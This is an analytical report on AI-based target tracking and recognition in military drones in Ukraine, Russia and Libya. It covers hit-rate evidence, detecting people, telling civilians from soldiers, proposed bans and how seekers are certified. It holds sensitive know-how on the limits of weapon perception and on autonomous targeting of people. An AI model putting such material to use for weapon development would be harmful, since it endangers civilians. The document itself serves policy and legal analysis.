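Targeting software can lose a target after locking on to it. In mid to late 2023, Russian forces began using a machine-vision lock-on function in their Lancet-3 attack drones. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), combat video from January 2024 shows one locking on to an armoured vehicle, then turning away at the last moment and hitting a pile of debris. Air Force testers would have called this a breaklock. The video doesn't show whether the tracker drifted off the vehicle or a recogniser mistook the debris for a vehicle.

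The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, uses a neural network to make such losses less likely. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a company test of its TFL-1 drone in a field outside Kyiv. The pilot selected an old car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. After a red flash confirmed the lock, the pilot let go of the control stick and the drone flew itself to the car. In combat, the software controls about the last 500 metres of the flight.

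The company gave CSIS a similar demonstration, in which one algorithm followed a truck and another controlled the flight, while a neural network kept adjusting the truck's outline. The company's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, told the Kyiv Independent that one of the biggest changes was the ability to recognise a target as it passes through shadows or along a line of trees. A tracker locked on to a set of pixels can lose the target in those conditions.

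Used like this, the network does an old job better, which is to keep the drone on the object that the pilot chose. But it might also make a different error. If a car disappears behind trees and a similar car comes out, a tracker that has learned what cars look like could follow the wrong one, whereas a contrast tracker would be more likely to lose its lock. Neither NPR nor CSIS gives a rate for either error.

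The TFL-1 can recognise objects as well as track them. One of the company's engineers told NPR that its network had learned from combat footage to recognise vehicles, light armour, tanks and flying objects, but that humans select the target. Azhnyuk told NPR that software of this kind can also let a user "choose a target autonomously". These statements can both be true, because a force can leave that function switched off. When CSIS interviewed the company, automatic targeting was a separate stage of development, still in testing. In all the public demonstrations of the TFL-1 described here, a pilot first chose the target.

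### Recognising targets by type

Software that classifies objects can also leave the choice to a pilot. Radio Svoboda's *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* (2026), an October report on Ukrainian forces, quotes an enthusiastic description of AI that detects a target from a kilometre away, when a person might not see it, and draws a square around it. The square could be a suggestion for the pilot or the start of an automatic attack. The headline, which means "Found it, hit it. Now without an operator", suggests an automatic attack.

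ZIR is a Ukrainian system that manufacturers can add to many kinds of drone. According to CSIS, it identifies infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery and armoured vehicles, among other types, and can lock on from a kilometre away. Its developers trained it on open-source data and want it eventually to fly, detect targets and attack them independently. The list of types doesn't specify which ones a drone may attack, since the software could use a "civilian car" category either to avoid cars or to find them.

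The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons*, which the news site ForUA (2026) reported on 20 August, counts more than 70 systems with AI or computer vision that Ukrainian units use to strike targets. The three functions it describes are navigating by comparing the ground with stored maps, recognising equipment and people, and staying locked on to a target. The ministry gives no breakdown, so the total could include many systems that never classify anything.

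The ministry also says that a human operator makes the final decision on selecting and attacking a target. That could mean the operator approves each object, but people also use such language for looser arrangements. Internetua (2026), a Ukrainian technology site, summarises a *Financial Times* report on drones that can recognise dozens of categories of military object within parameters the operator sets before launch. If such a drone attacked the first match it found, the operator would have chosen the category and the software would have selected the object, as with the missile that searches a stretch of sea for any enemy frigate.

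Some drones search for one particular object rather than a type of object. In a Ukrainian test that the Kyiv Independent attended, a reconnaissance drone photographed a car from every angle and sent the pictures to a cheap attack drone, which used them to find the same car. Britton and colleagues had a similar aim for missiles in 2005. A neural network used this way could let a person's choice of target guide the weapon over a much longer distance.

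Many longer-range drones use AI mainly to navigate. In *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* ("Russia's autonomous long-range weapons"), the Molfar Intelligence Institute and the Ukrainian news site AIN (2026) report that Russia's Geran-4, Geran-5 and Molniya drones can navigate by camera when satellite signals are jammed. They compare this with DSMAC, the Tomahawk's scene-matching system, which also determined the missile's position rather than the target's. Ukraine's long-range Lyutyi can fly parts of its route by itself, but CSIS found that the final approach was mainly manual.

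The Molniya therefore provides little evidence about learned target recognition, even though reports describe it as an AI drone. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* uses it mainly as an example of how Russia develops weapons. Civilian engineers and volunteers built the early versions, and the state paid for mass production once the drone proved effective.

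### The V2U

Russia's V2U is the best-documented candidate for a drone that selects its own targets. Ukrainian military intelligence says the drone can search for and choose targets with AI, in a statement quoted in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025). Its first known combat use was in February 2025, in Ukraine's Sumy region, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025).

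Ukrainian specialists who examined captured V2U drones found a camera, a computer able to run recognition software, and equipment that military intelligence thinks the drone uses to compare the ground with stored images. These parts make autonomous target selection possible, but they do not show which objects the software accepts as targets or whether a person has to approve an attack.

Analysts disagree about whether an operator can control the V2U. Long War Journal reports that a pilot can fly it by hand over a mobile phone network. CSIS's Russia study, written in the war's fifth year, says that Ukrainian analysis of intercepted V2Us found no parts for operator control, and concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous system in combat. Both accounts could be right, but about different batches, since Long War Journal also reports changes to the design.

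A missing radio link is good evidence that nobody picked the target during the flight, but weaker evidence that the drone picked it, because a person could have entered a position before launch. CSIS also relies on the drones' behaviour, including flights in jammed areas and attacks in groups.

How the V2U recognises targets is just as uncertain. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine’s best weapons* describes it as looking for matches with "pre-loaded images" of valuable vehicles. Taken literally, that would be template matching, but journalists may use the phrase loosely for a network trained on such images, and military intelligence linked the stored images to navigation. If the literal description is right, the clearest example of a drone choosing targets in this war might not use a learned classifier to choose them.

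One reported attack shows how hard it is to interpret the V2U drone's behaviour. In May 2025 Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian expert who has inspected captured V2Us, described a strike by seven V2Us on the village of Velykyi Burluk. He said the drones had apparently detected vehicles near a parcel office and people at a nearby market, and formed a circle before diving.

Long War Journal suggests two explanations, assuming that the targets were civilian and the drones identified them autonomously. The software may have failed to tell civilian targets from military ones, or its developers may have set it to accept civilian vehicles because soldiers on both sides use them. If an operator can control the drone, a third possibility is that a person chose the place. A better classifier might have prevented the attack only in the first case.

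Articles about the V2U often share sources, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* traces its information to captured drones and Beskrestnov's posts. His estimate of 30 to 50 flights a day also appears in the Institute for the Study of War's report, which attributes related observations to an unnamed Ukrainian electronic warfare expert. Ukrinform's *Ukraine’s forces shoot down Russia’s new AI-powered drone in Donetsk region* cites a separate source, a Ukrainian corps that shot one down near Pokrovsk. The corps's report supports the claim that Russia used the V2U on several parts of the front, but the wreck does not show how the drone chose its target.

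### Ukrainian claims of autonomous attacks

Ukrainian developer Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi claimed to *New Scientist* that in an earlier trial near Bakhmut, drones lost contact with their operators on entering an area, then searched for targets and attacked them. According to Internetua's summary (2026), destroyed vehicles and dead Russian soldiers were later found there. Glavnoe (2026), another Ukrainian site, says only that the drones may have killed people.

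This evidence is weak because it comes from one developer and, with no operator connected, other weapons could have caused some of the damage. The date is also unclear. Both sites put the trial about two years before June 2026, but Internetua also places it during Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive. Internetua reports that such drones are not widely used.

In May 2025 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, announced that a "mothership" drone could find, identify and strike targets using two smaller drones it carried. The Institute for the Study of War considered the drone's effectiveness and degree of autonomy unclear because battlefield testing was still under way.

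The evidence for the main systems differs in kind as well as in strength:

| System | Reported function | Best public evidence | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFL-1 (Ukraine) | Follows a target that the pilot selects, and can recognise types of vehicle | A reporter watched a company test, and dozens of units use the drone | How often it loses or switches targets in combat |
| Lancet-3 (Russia) | Locks on to a target and follows it | Combat videos, including one of a failure | Whether it can reliably recognise anything by itself |
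| Molniya (Russia) | Navigates by camera | Molfar and AIN's investigation | Whether any version classifies targets |
| V2U (Russia) | Searches for targets and selects them | Captured drones, intelligence statements and reported strikes | What the software accepts and what people decide beforehand |
| More than 70 Ukrainian systems | Navigation, recognition or lock-on | A ministry statement | How many systems perform each function |

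### Hit rates

Pilots, soldiers and manufacturers give very different success rates for drones with and without last-stage guidance.

| Drones or pilots | Reported success | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Most small FPV missions | 10–15% | Front-line operators, in interviews with CSIS |
| Highly skilled pilots | 30–50% | Front-line operators, in interviews with CSIS |
| Drones with autonomous guidance | 70–80% | Military and company interviewees, according to CSIS |
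| One brigade before and after using The Fourth Law's products | 20%, then 80% | The company's founder, in the Kyiv Independent |

The figures consistently show that the guidance helps, as expected, because a drone that can finish its attack without a radio link is less vulnerable to jamming. The size of the gain is much less certain. CSIS puts it at three to four times, but a rise in the hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80% could be a gain of 3.5 to eight times. For highly skilled pilots, who already hit in 30–50% of missions, the gain would be only about 1.4 to 2.7 times.

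CSIS also reports that a successful attack can now take one or two drones instead of eight or nine. This may not be separate evidence from the success rates, because interviewees could have worked out one set of figures from the other. If each drone has a 10–15% chance of success, a successful attack takes seven to ten drones on average, and at 70–80% it takes one or two.

It is also unclear whether the figures include drones that crash or lose contact before the pilot can lock on to a target. If half of all drones are lost this way and 80% of the rest hit, the success rate is 80% per lock but only 40% per launch. The difference matters because a Ukrainian manufacturer told the Institute for the Study of War's sources in May 2025 that units struggled to bring small drones with machine vision within range of a target.

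Azhnyuk called the brigade's results preliminary. The number of flights is not public. If there were ten, eight hits would be compatible with a true hit rate of about 44% to 97%. The brigade may also have gained experience or chosen easier targets over the same period.

A hit in these figures may not mean that the drone destroyed its target. Operators told CSIS that they expect the drone to strike within a "reasonable" distance of the selected point, so it will probably hit a tank but may miss its weak spots. A hit rate also does not measure recognition, because a drone can accurately follow a civilian car that the pilot has mistaken for a military one.

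The Ukrainian defence ministry has published a recognition figure, but for a different task. Its Avengers Labs software detects 70% of the enemy equipment visible in video streams that soldiers share through a battlefield information system. The ministry does not say how often the software mistakes other things for enemy equipment, an error that would matter more than a missed detection to anyone near a drone that acted on the result.

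### Moving targets, weather and decoys

The manufacturer quoted by the Institute for the Study of War called machine vision on small front-line drones "raw", saying that it had trouble following moving targets and that the cameras could not recognise a target from 500 metres. The manufacturer said that last-stage guidance normally worked on larger, fixed-wing drones that fly farther. These comments carry some weight because manufacturers usually have a reason to praise their products.

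In the test with the photographed car, rain blurred the attack drone's camera and sent the drone off course for about 20 minutes. The operators did not intervene, and the drone eventually found the car. The detour did no harm in a field with one practice target, but a drone that wandered for 20 minutes over a town would pass many more objects that it could mistake for its target.

Both armies put out decoys such as inflatable tanks and dummy guns. Visual-tracking software follows whatever the pilot selects, so a decoy works if the pilot mistakes it for a real target. If the drone classifies targets itself, the decoy works only when the network misclassifies it.

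CSIS's Ukraine study reports that AI can identify decoys that a human eye would miss, but it also lists decoys and camouflage among the main problems for automatic recognition. It gives no error rates for people or software. Engineers keep retraining their networks on new battlefield data to keep up with the other side's tricks, so a network's performance against earlier decoys may poorly predict its performance against new ones.

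Training data limit what networks can tell apart. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that most of the footage collected in Ukraine comes from cheap analogue cameras. Networks trained on it can distinguish a tank from a person, but the problem of distinguishing a soldier from a civilian "has not been solved".

### From 2024 to the end of 2026

In 2024 Janes, a defence publisher, reported that Ukraine was using AI drones against targets that the operator had usually selected in advance. Such drones were still rare. According to CSIS, Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI functions that year, out of nearly 2 million in total, or about one in 200.

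The Institute for the Study of War concluded in June 2025 that neither Ukraine nor Russia had used drones with AI or machine learning at scale. Both armies had turned to drones steered through a fibre-optic cable, which cannot be jammed and did not depend on immature software. The institute classed lock-on as a limited machine-learning function and used "AI" only for more advanced abilities, such as identifying and selecting targets independently.

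Later reports show that lock-on spread. The Kyiv Independent reported, in an article published after August 2025, that it was "fairly standard" on FPV drones. In August 2026 the defence ministry counted more than 200 companies making AI-enabled drones and set a goal of equipping every front-line drone with computer vision and AI. NPR found in October that the TFL-1 alone was used by dozens of units. The institute's conclusion about scale is therefore out of date for visual tracking.

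The speed of the change is harder to establish. Ukraine says the number of AI-assisted strikes rose tenfold in 2026, according to Internetua's summary of the *Financial Times* report. Without a starting figure, the rise could be from 1% of strikes to 10%, or from a much smaller share. "AI-assisted" could also cover anything from navigation to target selection.

Reported recognition distances don't show clear progress either. The manufacturer complained about 500 metres in May 2025. CSIS had reported an average of one kilometre in combat by June 2025, when the Institute for the Study of War cited its study, and Radio Svoboda also reported detection at a kilometre in October 2026. The reports probably describe different drones, cameras and targets.

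There is less evidence that drones now choose their own targets on a large scale. Azhnyuk told the Kyiv Independent that full autonomy was possible in one-off demonstrations, but that mass use was still far off. About a year later, his company's staff told NPR that humans select the target. President Zelenskyy warned in 2026 that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as the following year, which implies he did not think it generally did so yet.

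In November 2026, Molfar and AIN judged Russia to be closer to that point. They distinguish drones that stay on an object an operator has chosen from more advanced drones that detect and classify potential targets. In theory, an operator still confirms the target a more advanced drone selects. Molfar and AIN argue that Russia could already remove this step with existing technology and has a strong reason to, because autonomous drones could attack moving targets far beyond radio range.

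They also argue that large numbers of cheap drones would make up for a 25% error rate. That is true if an error only wastes a drone, but if errors include attacks on the wrong object, sending more drones increases the harm. At 40 attacks a day, which is in the middle of Beskrestnov's range for the V2U, a 25% rate of wrong targets would mean ten mistaken attacks a day.

Between 2024 and 2026, visual tracking went from rare to common, and some drones began to classify the objects in view. The V2U is a credible example of a drone that selects targets in combat, but even 50 flights a day is few compared with the roughly 5,500 drones a day that Ukraine alone acquired in 2024.

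### Selected videos and missing records

Armies and companies decide which drone videos the public sees. Suppose a drone hits its target in 30 out of 100 flights and its unit publishes 20 videos, all of them hits. Every video would be genuine, but viewers could not tell from them that most flights failed.

The public record is thinnest for the last stage of a flight when software controls the drone alone. Last-stage guidance matters most when the radio link fails, but that failure normally also cuts off the drone's video. Unless another drone is watching, nobody may know what the weapon did after it lost contact. Flights that keep the link leave better records, but in those the pilot could have corrected the software's mistakes.

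Even a complete video would not show how the drone recognised its target, because a drone can hit a truck using a contrast tracker, a template matcher or a neural network. To identify the method, investigators would need the software, which developers encrypt so that an enemy cannot copy it from a captured drone. A software update can also change what a drone treats as a target without changing any visible part.

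People who describe these weapons also have reasons to exaggerate what the weapons can do. Bondar suspects that marketing drives much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones, because companies need a selling point. Military intelligence may want to draw attention to an enemy's new weapon and the foreign parts in it. Other officials keep quiet, as Ukrainian officials did when CSIS asked about the technology in long-range drones.

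Drone units may already keep records that could settle much of this. For each flight, the records would need to include what the software detected, what the pilot selected, whether the lock held and what the drone hit. Comparing these flights with similar missions that used simpler trackers would then show how much the neural network contributed.

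## Whether learned perception opens people and cluttered places to attack

Handcrafted seekers did best against ships, tanks and radars, which are large or distinctive and often stand in the open. If neural networks let forces send weapons after people, small vehicles and targets in towns or woods, they widen the range of targets as well as improving the seeker. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, describes a shift of this kind, from older autonomous systems that stayed near their users and reacted to simple targets such as incoming projectiles to newer ones that are more mobile and recognise more complex targets.

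Some weapons attacked people without an operator long before deep learning. Learned perception is therefore not necessary for targeting people, but it may add range, mobility or selectivity.

### Mines and sentry guns

An anti-personnel mine explodes whenever the pressure on it or the pull on its tripwire exceeds a set limit, so a child can set it off as easily as a soldier. Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* quotes a description of landmines as "essentially simple autonomous weapons".

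South Korea's SGR-A1, a sentry gun built for the border with North Korea, uses cameras to detect people. Sentry guns could not tell a soldier from a civilian when SIPRI surveyed them in 2017.

Mines and sentry guns can use simple sensors because they stay in one place. A fixed camera always sees the same ground, so its software can look for anything that changes, but from a moving drone the whole picture changes constantly. A fixed weapon's location also largely determines who it targets. Few civilians enter a closed border strip, so an army may accept a gun there that reacts to any person, but in a town the same gun would treat everyone as a target.

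| Weapon | How it detects a person | Where it can attack | What it can reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mine | Pressure or a tripwire | Where someone laid it | Anything too light to set it off |
| Sentry gun | Cameras and simple recognition software | Within range of its post | Some animals and objects, but not civilians |
| Drone with a learned person detector | A network trained on images of people | Anywhere it can fly | More animals and objects, and perhaps unarmed people |

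A moving weapon could also use a handwritten rule. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, the philosopher Sparrow (2015) suggests one that would classify a person-sized heat source as an enemy soldier if a radar reflection typical of a firearm came from within half a metre of it. He presents no test of this rule, which would also classify a farmer carrying a shotgun as an enemy soldier.

### Finding a person

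A template library can work for tanks because their hulls keep their shape. People bend, crouch, lie down and carry things. If each arm and leg could take only five positions, there would be 625 postures. With one template for every 10 degrees of heading, the library would need 22,500 templates at a single size, compared with 36 for a vehicle. Clothing also changes the pattern of warm and cool areas in a thermal image, and a wall that hides the legs removes much of what the template has to match.

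A looser rule that accepts any warm patch of about the right size avoids some of these problems. A distant person appears in a thermal image as a small warm patch, and *Multimodal Object Detection Under Sparse Forest-Canopy Occlusion* (2026) notes that people often stand out strongly from natural backgrounds, especially in poor light. The rule will find many people, but also deer, dogs and sun-heated rocks. A network can learn from examples to reject some of these false matches, and to recognise a person from only the head and shoulders.

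*HIT-UAV* (Suo, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents 2,898 thermal images taken by high-flying drones over places such as schools, car parks, roads and playgrounds. Standard detectors found people and vehicles in them very well, which the researchers attribute to the lack of irrelevant detail in thermal images. But these places are mostly open, so the high scores are weak evidence of how well the detectors would work in woods or ruins.

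Scores are much lower in harder conditions. The first three results in the next table come from search-and-rescue studies that *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (2026) summarises. The other two come from *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, which tested networks on unpublished military footage from France and Norway.

| Test | Result |
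|---|---|
| HERIDAL, a benchmark of aerial search photographs | The detector found 84% of people, and 79% of its detections were correct |
| The same detector on 18,759 frames from a real search | No useful lead |
| Colour images of forest from about 300 metres up, taken during a police search | Less than 3.5% of detections were correct |
| Military footage, people larger than 96 by 96 pixels | Average precision of at least 58% |
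| Military footage from the air, people and vehicles smaller than 32 by 32 pixels | Average precision of 10% at most |

In Manzini and Murphy's test during a real search, the detector produced no lead, but the missing woman may not have been in any of the frames. It did miss members of the search team and label bushes, rocks and branches as people. In the police search, the software flagged anything unusual and produced at least 27 false detections for every correct one. Rescuers can check each detection, but a weapon that selected its own targets might attack whatever it misidentified.

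The military scores probably understate what an army could achieve, because the networks were trained on civilian pictures and the scoring penalised loosely fitting boxes. Even under a more lenient standard, the best network reached only 27% on aerial images. Small size is a large part of the difficulty. If an image 640 pixels wide shows 70 metres of ground, a person lying down is only about 16 pixels long.

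### Woods and towns

Networks trained to recognise vehicles on open ground did badly in cities and woodland, so a force that wants to attack in towns needs training images from similar towns. With those images, a network can learn many partly hidden views of a small vehicle, while a template library would need a new entry for each. This is the best technical argument that learned perception lets seekers work in more settings.

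People are harder to find in cluttered places than vehicles are, because a branch or doorway can hide most of a person. *NOMAD* (2023) is a collection of 42,825 video frames, labelled on a ten-level scale for how much of each person's body is visible. It was made because detectors find people much less reliably from the air than from the ground, and earlier aerial collections had not addressed the problem of partly hidden people.

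*Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* attributes the strongest result for detecting people under trees to a rescue technique called airborne optical sectioning. The technique combines thermal images taken along the flight path so that the leaves blur and the ground stays sharp. This step uses geometry and needs no neural network, so learning is not the only advance that makes woods easier to search.

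Some newer networks also let a user describe the object in words, so they have no fixed target library. *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (2026) tested such detectors on images of people and lost belongings in forests. Whether a detector found a particular person depended on what else the user had asked it to find, and it could relabel a person as a belonging. If a weapon used such a detector, its operators could name a new kind of target just before launch, but testers could not try every wording in advance.

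### Telling a soldier from a civilian

The law of war protects most people a drone might find. *Targeting people* (2019), a policy note from the British organisation Article 36, explains that they include civilians who are not taking a direct part in the fighting, and fighters who are captive, have surrendered, or are defenceless because they are wounded, sick or unconscious. Attackers must do everything feasible to check that a target is not protected.

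*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that in a war between uniformed armies, software mainly has to match clothing to an enemy uniform, and that machines can already do this, but it gives no error rate. A uniform may be easy to recognise in a close photograph, but a thermal camera does not record its colour, and a person who spans only 16 pixels shows little detail.

In many civil wars, fighters wear ordinary clothes and civilians carry guns for protection. The essay proposes that a weapon used in such wars should treat each person as a civilian until they use a weapon against soldiers or other people the law protects. This rule would spare armed civilians who were not fighting. The essay acknowledges that it would also miss lookouts and people laying bombs, who may be lawful targets but are hard to recognise by sight.

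*HMD Vision-based Teleoperating UGV and UAV for Hostile Environment using Deep Learning* (2016) used a much cruder rule, training a network to find guns and treating anyone holding one as a "probable terrorist". The network could be excellent at finding guns and still not help distinguish an armed shopkeeper from a fighter.

None of these works measured how often software mistakes civilians for soldiers in aerial images. More direct evidence comes from Bondar, who judged that the problem "has not been solved" in networks trained on footage from Ukraine, but this is one analyst's assessment, not a measured error rate.

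Some older sensors avoided mistaking civilians for targets because civilians lacked the property the sensors measured. The researcher Zachary Kallenborn makes this point in a Verge article reproduced in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. A radar-homing weapon would ignore a child walking down a street because the child does not carry a powerful radar. An image classifier can recognize more kinds of targets, but it might mistake the child for a soldier.

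### Recognising surrender and wounds

A seeker that identified enemy soldiers perfectly could still attack people unlawfully, because soldiers who surrender are no longer legitimate targets. Sparrow argues that surrender is harder to recognise than a soldier because the software has to recognise what people are doing, such as dropping their weapons, leaving cover and raising their hands. The signals also vary between countries and types of unit, so he concludes that recognising surrender means recognising an intention.

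Soldiers can also pretend to surrender. If a drone always spared people with raised hands, soldiers could raise their hands, wait for it to leave and start fighting again. But a drone designed to give the gesture less weight might kill people who were really surrendering.

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* replies that the law requires soldiers who want to surrender to make this clear, so a weapon does not have to read minds. The essay says that software can reliably recognise patterns such as raised hands and discarded weapons, and that some existing autonomous weapons already do so. This answers part of Sparrow's argument, because a camera can see a clear gesture. The reply is less convincing for a soldier half hidden by a wall, and the essay again gives no error rates.

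Wounded people may be unable to make any gesture. According to the essay, the law judges attackers by the information reasonably available to them, so it holds a pilot to a lower standard than a soldier in the same trench as the wounded person. By that reasoning, a drone with a good camera a few metres away would have to meet a higher standard than one that can barely see its target.

In *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem*, Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues (2023) propose training networks to recognise wounded and surrendering people by their posture. The researchers, from German military institutions, do not test the idea. They point out that the software would have to distinguish the wounded from soldiers lying in ambush, who may look much the same from above. They also suggest putting radio tags on all portable weapons and treating anyone without a tag as protected. An army could defeat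 that system by removing the tags from its weapons.

Sparrow describes three standards a weapon might have to meet: matching what soldiers actually achieve, matching what they would achieve if they made every reasonable effort, or being nearly perfect. Suppose soldiers in combat recognise 80 of every 100 surrenders and would recognise 95 if they made every reasonable effort. A drone that recognised 90 would meet only the first standard. Without real figures to replace these invented ones, nobody can say which standard a drone meets.

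Recognising a surrender is also only part of accepting it. DCAF's *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law* divides surrender into an attempt, its processing and its completion. A drone that cannot take prisoners could recognise the attempt but would need soldiers nearby for the rest.

Sparrow considers the problem less serious for weapons on a "tight leash", which can do little on their own between launch and impact. A missile that arrives within minutes gives its targets little time to surrender. A drone that searches for an hour is on a "long leash", and the people it finds may have surrendered since its launch. Learned perception makes this problem more common if it leads forces to send weapons on long searches for people.

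### Whether better recognition would spare civilians

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* illustrates the humanitarian case with an enemy headquarters in a city, with soldiers and five to ten civilians inside. A bomb would kill everyone in the building. A small armed drone that recognises uniforms and weapons would kill the soldiers, but also three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. The essay concludes that if the law permits the bomb, it requires the attacker to use the drone instead.

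The conclusion depends on what the commander would otherwise have done. If the commander would have called off the attack rather than kill civilians with a bomb, the drone adds three to five civilian deaths. The example also assumes that the commander knows the drone's mistakes in advance. Networks' poor results in new scenes give reason to doubt that.

Supporters compare such weapons with people rather than with perfection. Trabucco's *Beyond the Ban* compares them with human soldiers. A 2013 UN report by Christof Heyns, excerpted by Rešlová, noted that human conduct in war does not always set a very high standard.

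To test the claim, researchers would need to show soldiers and software the same scenes and count their mistakes separately for civilians, fighters, and people who are wounded or surrendering. *Psych-Occlusion* (2024) tested people on an easier task, finding a person in aerial images. It used 500 surveys of 13 images each, taken from five distances between 10 and 90 metres, with people hidden to different degrees. Running detectors on the same images would give a direct comparison, although the participants were not tired, frightened or under fire.

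Combat records would also have to include the number of attacks. Suppose soldiers strike the wrong person in 10% of 100 attacks, and drones do so in 5% of 1,000. The drones have half the error rate but cause 50 mistaken strikes instead of 10. A lower error rate would spare civilians overall only if the number of attacks rose by a smaller factor than the error rate fell.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

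The best-known report of a learned weapon attacking people comes from the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021). It describes a 2020 offensive by forces of the UN-backed government against troops loyal to General Khalifa Haftar. According to the panel, convoys and retreating troops were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by armed drones or by "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", a small Turkish attack drone. The panel wrote that these systems were programmed to attack without a data connection to the operator.

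The panel did not specify which attacks the Kargu-2 carried out, or whether it had a connection at the time. Drones can also attack without a connection by staying on a target the pilot has marked, as many in Ukraine do. The panel's phrase "fire, forget and find" suggests that the weapon searched for targets, but the panel described no particular attack in which it did so.

Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) pointed out that it is also unclear whether the drone killed anyone. The Verge read the report as saying that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" from the drones and autonomous weapons. In the report, the phrase follows a mention of air-defence systems and seems to describe their losses.

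The panel draws on confidential military sources, UN reporting, published analyses and social media commentary for its account of the fighting, but does not say which of these supports the sentence about programming.

The manufacturer, STM, had advertised machine-learning software for use against targets including vehicles and people. But after the UN report, it denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*, and its chief executive told reporters that an operator has to press a button, according to EurAsian Times. STM had a commercial reason to advertise the software and a political reason to deny autonomous strikes. A Turkish official, Demir, also rejected the report in TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, but he was describing how Turkey's own forces issue orders, which doesn't establish what happened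 in Libya.

The evidence from Libya supports only the conclusion that a drone advertised as able to recognise people was probably present in the war. Stop Killer Robots' *Response to report of killer robots in Libya* goes further and treats the report as showing that autonomous weapons had been used there. Kallenborn explains that better evidence is hard to get because a Kargu-2 looks the same whether a person or its software chooses the target.

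The UN report also lists anti-personnel mines among the weapons supplied to Haftar's side. These mines can attack people without an operator, and confirming this doesn't require examining any software.

### Proposals to ban weapons that target people

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to apply force directly against people. In its 2021 statement, reproduced by Rešlová, the ICRC objects on ethical grounds that these weapons replace human decisions about life and death with sensors and software. The proposed ban does not depend on the method of recognition, so it would cover a drone that attacked any warm object of human size as well as one that used a neural network. But the ICRC considers machine learning an additional danger because it makes a weapon's effects harder to anticipate.

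Human Rights Watch also favours a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people. States were due to discuss a possible agreement in Geneva on 16–20 November 2026 (Travers, *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*, 2026). Human Rights Watch warned beforehand, in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), that failure to act would leave civilians "dangerously exposed".

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* opposes general bans and would judge each use by the weapon's reliability and where a commander sends it. Better test results could therefore change its conclusion about a particular drone, but they would not remove the ICRC's ethical objection.

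The ICRC would allow some autonomous attacks on objects, even though a weapon that recognises tanks also kills their crews. It recommends limiting where and for how long such weapons operate, including by keeping them away from civilians. It also suggests restricting them to objects that are military by nature, which would exclude an ordinary pickup even when fighters were using it.

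## How each kind of seeker is tested and certified

Before a force issues a new seeker, engineers have to show that it does what the force ordered. The process they use predates neural networks, beginning with written requirements and ending with firing real missiles. Most of it still works for a learned recogniser, except the check that connects the requirements to the software.

### The steps before a seeker enters service

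Officials first specify what the weapon must do, and engineers turn this into software requirements. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a policy usually called JSP 936, describes three levels: what the whole system must do, what the software must contribute, and how the software will do it. In conventional software, engineers can trace a requirement to its code and tests, and back again.

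If the weapon must ignore cars, the software requirement might be to reject anything shorter than five metres, and the detailed requirement might be to calculate length from the object's distance and its size in the image. A few lines of code compare that length with the limit, and a tester can check them with objects of 4.9 and 5.1 metres.

Such tracing shows that engineers built what the requirements described, but the requirements may still be wrong. Software that homed on the largest radar echo could pass every such check and still steer a missile into a container ship.

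Next, in laboratory simulation, the seeker sits on a moving mount and receives an artificial scene, while a computer calculates the missile's flight and changes the scene to match. Engineers can run thousands of approaches this way, but only in scenes they know how to model. An aircraft then carries the seeker over real targets without releasing it, and recorders store the sensor data and the seeker's output. Finally, crews fire complete missiles at targets. These tests are the most realistic, but also the most expensive because each one uses up a missile.

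| Step | Rules and templates | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Written requirements | Cover the targets, distances and weather | Must also cover the training and test data |
| Tracing the software | Works for each limit and template | Works for the surrounding code, but not for the weights |
| Laboratory simulation | The scene has to reproduce what the rules or templates measure | The scene has to reproduce anything the network may have learned to use |
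| Carried flights | Test recognition on real targets | The same, and engineers must keep recordings for testing separate from those for training |
| Live firings | Test the complete weapon | The same |

To test a heat limit in simulation, engineers mainly need to get the temperatures right. A network may also respond to details they didn't try to make realistic, such as the texture of simulated grass. The UK Ministry of Defence advises care in validating artificial data because AI "can cue on different features of the data than a human". Gray lists checking simulated target signatures among the difficulties for missile seekers.

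### What replaces tracing

JSP 936 acknowledges that with machine learning, requirements often can't be traced to the most detailed level of the system. Engineers can trace the code that reads the camera, runs the network's layers and steers the missile, but they can't identify the weights that reject objects shorter than five metres, and there may be no such group of weights.

Under the policy, developers instead show that the training method and the data requirements together meet the intent of the higher-level requirement. They must keep three separate datasets: one to train the network, one to decide when it has trained enough, and one for a separate team to verify the result. The data should be relevant to the conditions of use, cover the range of possible inputs, include enough examples of rare types, and match the real sensor.

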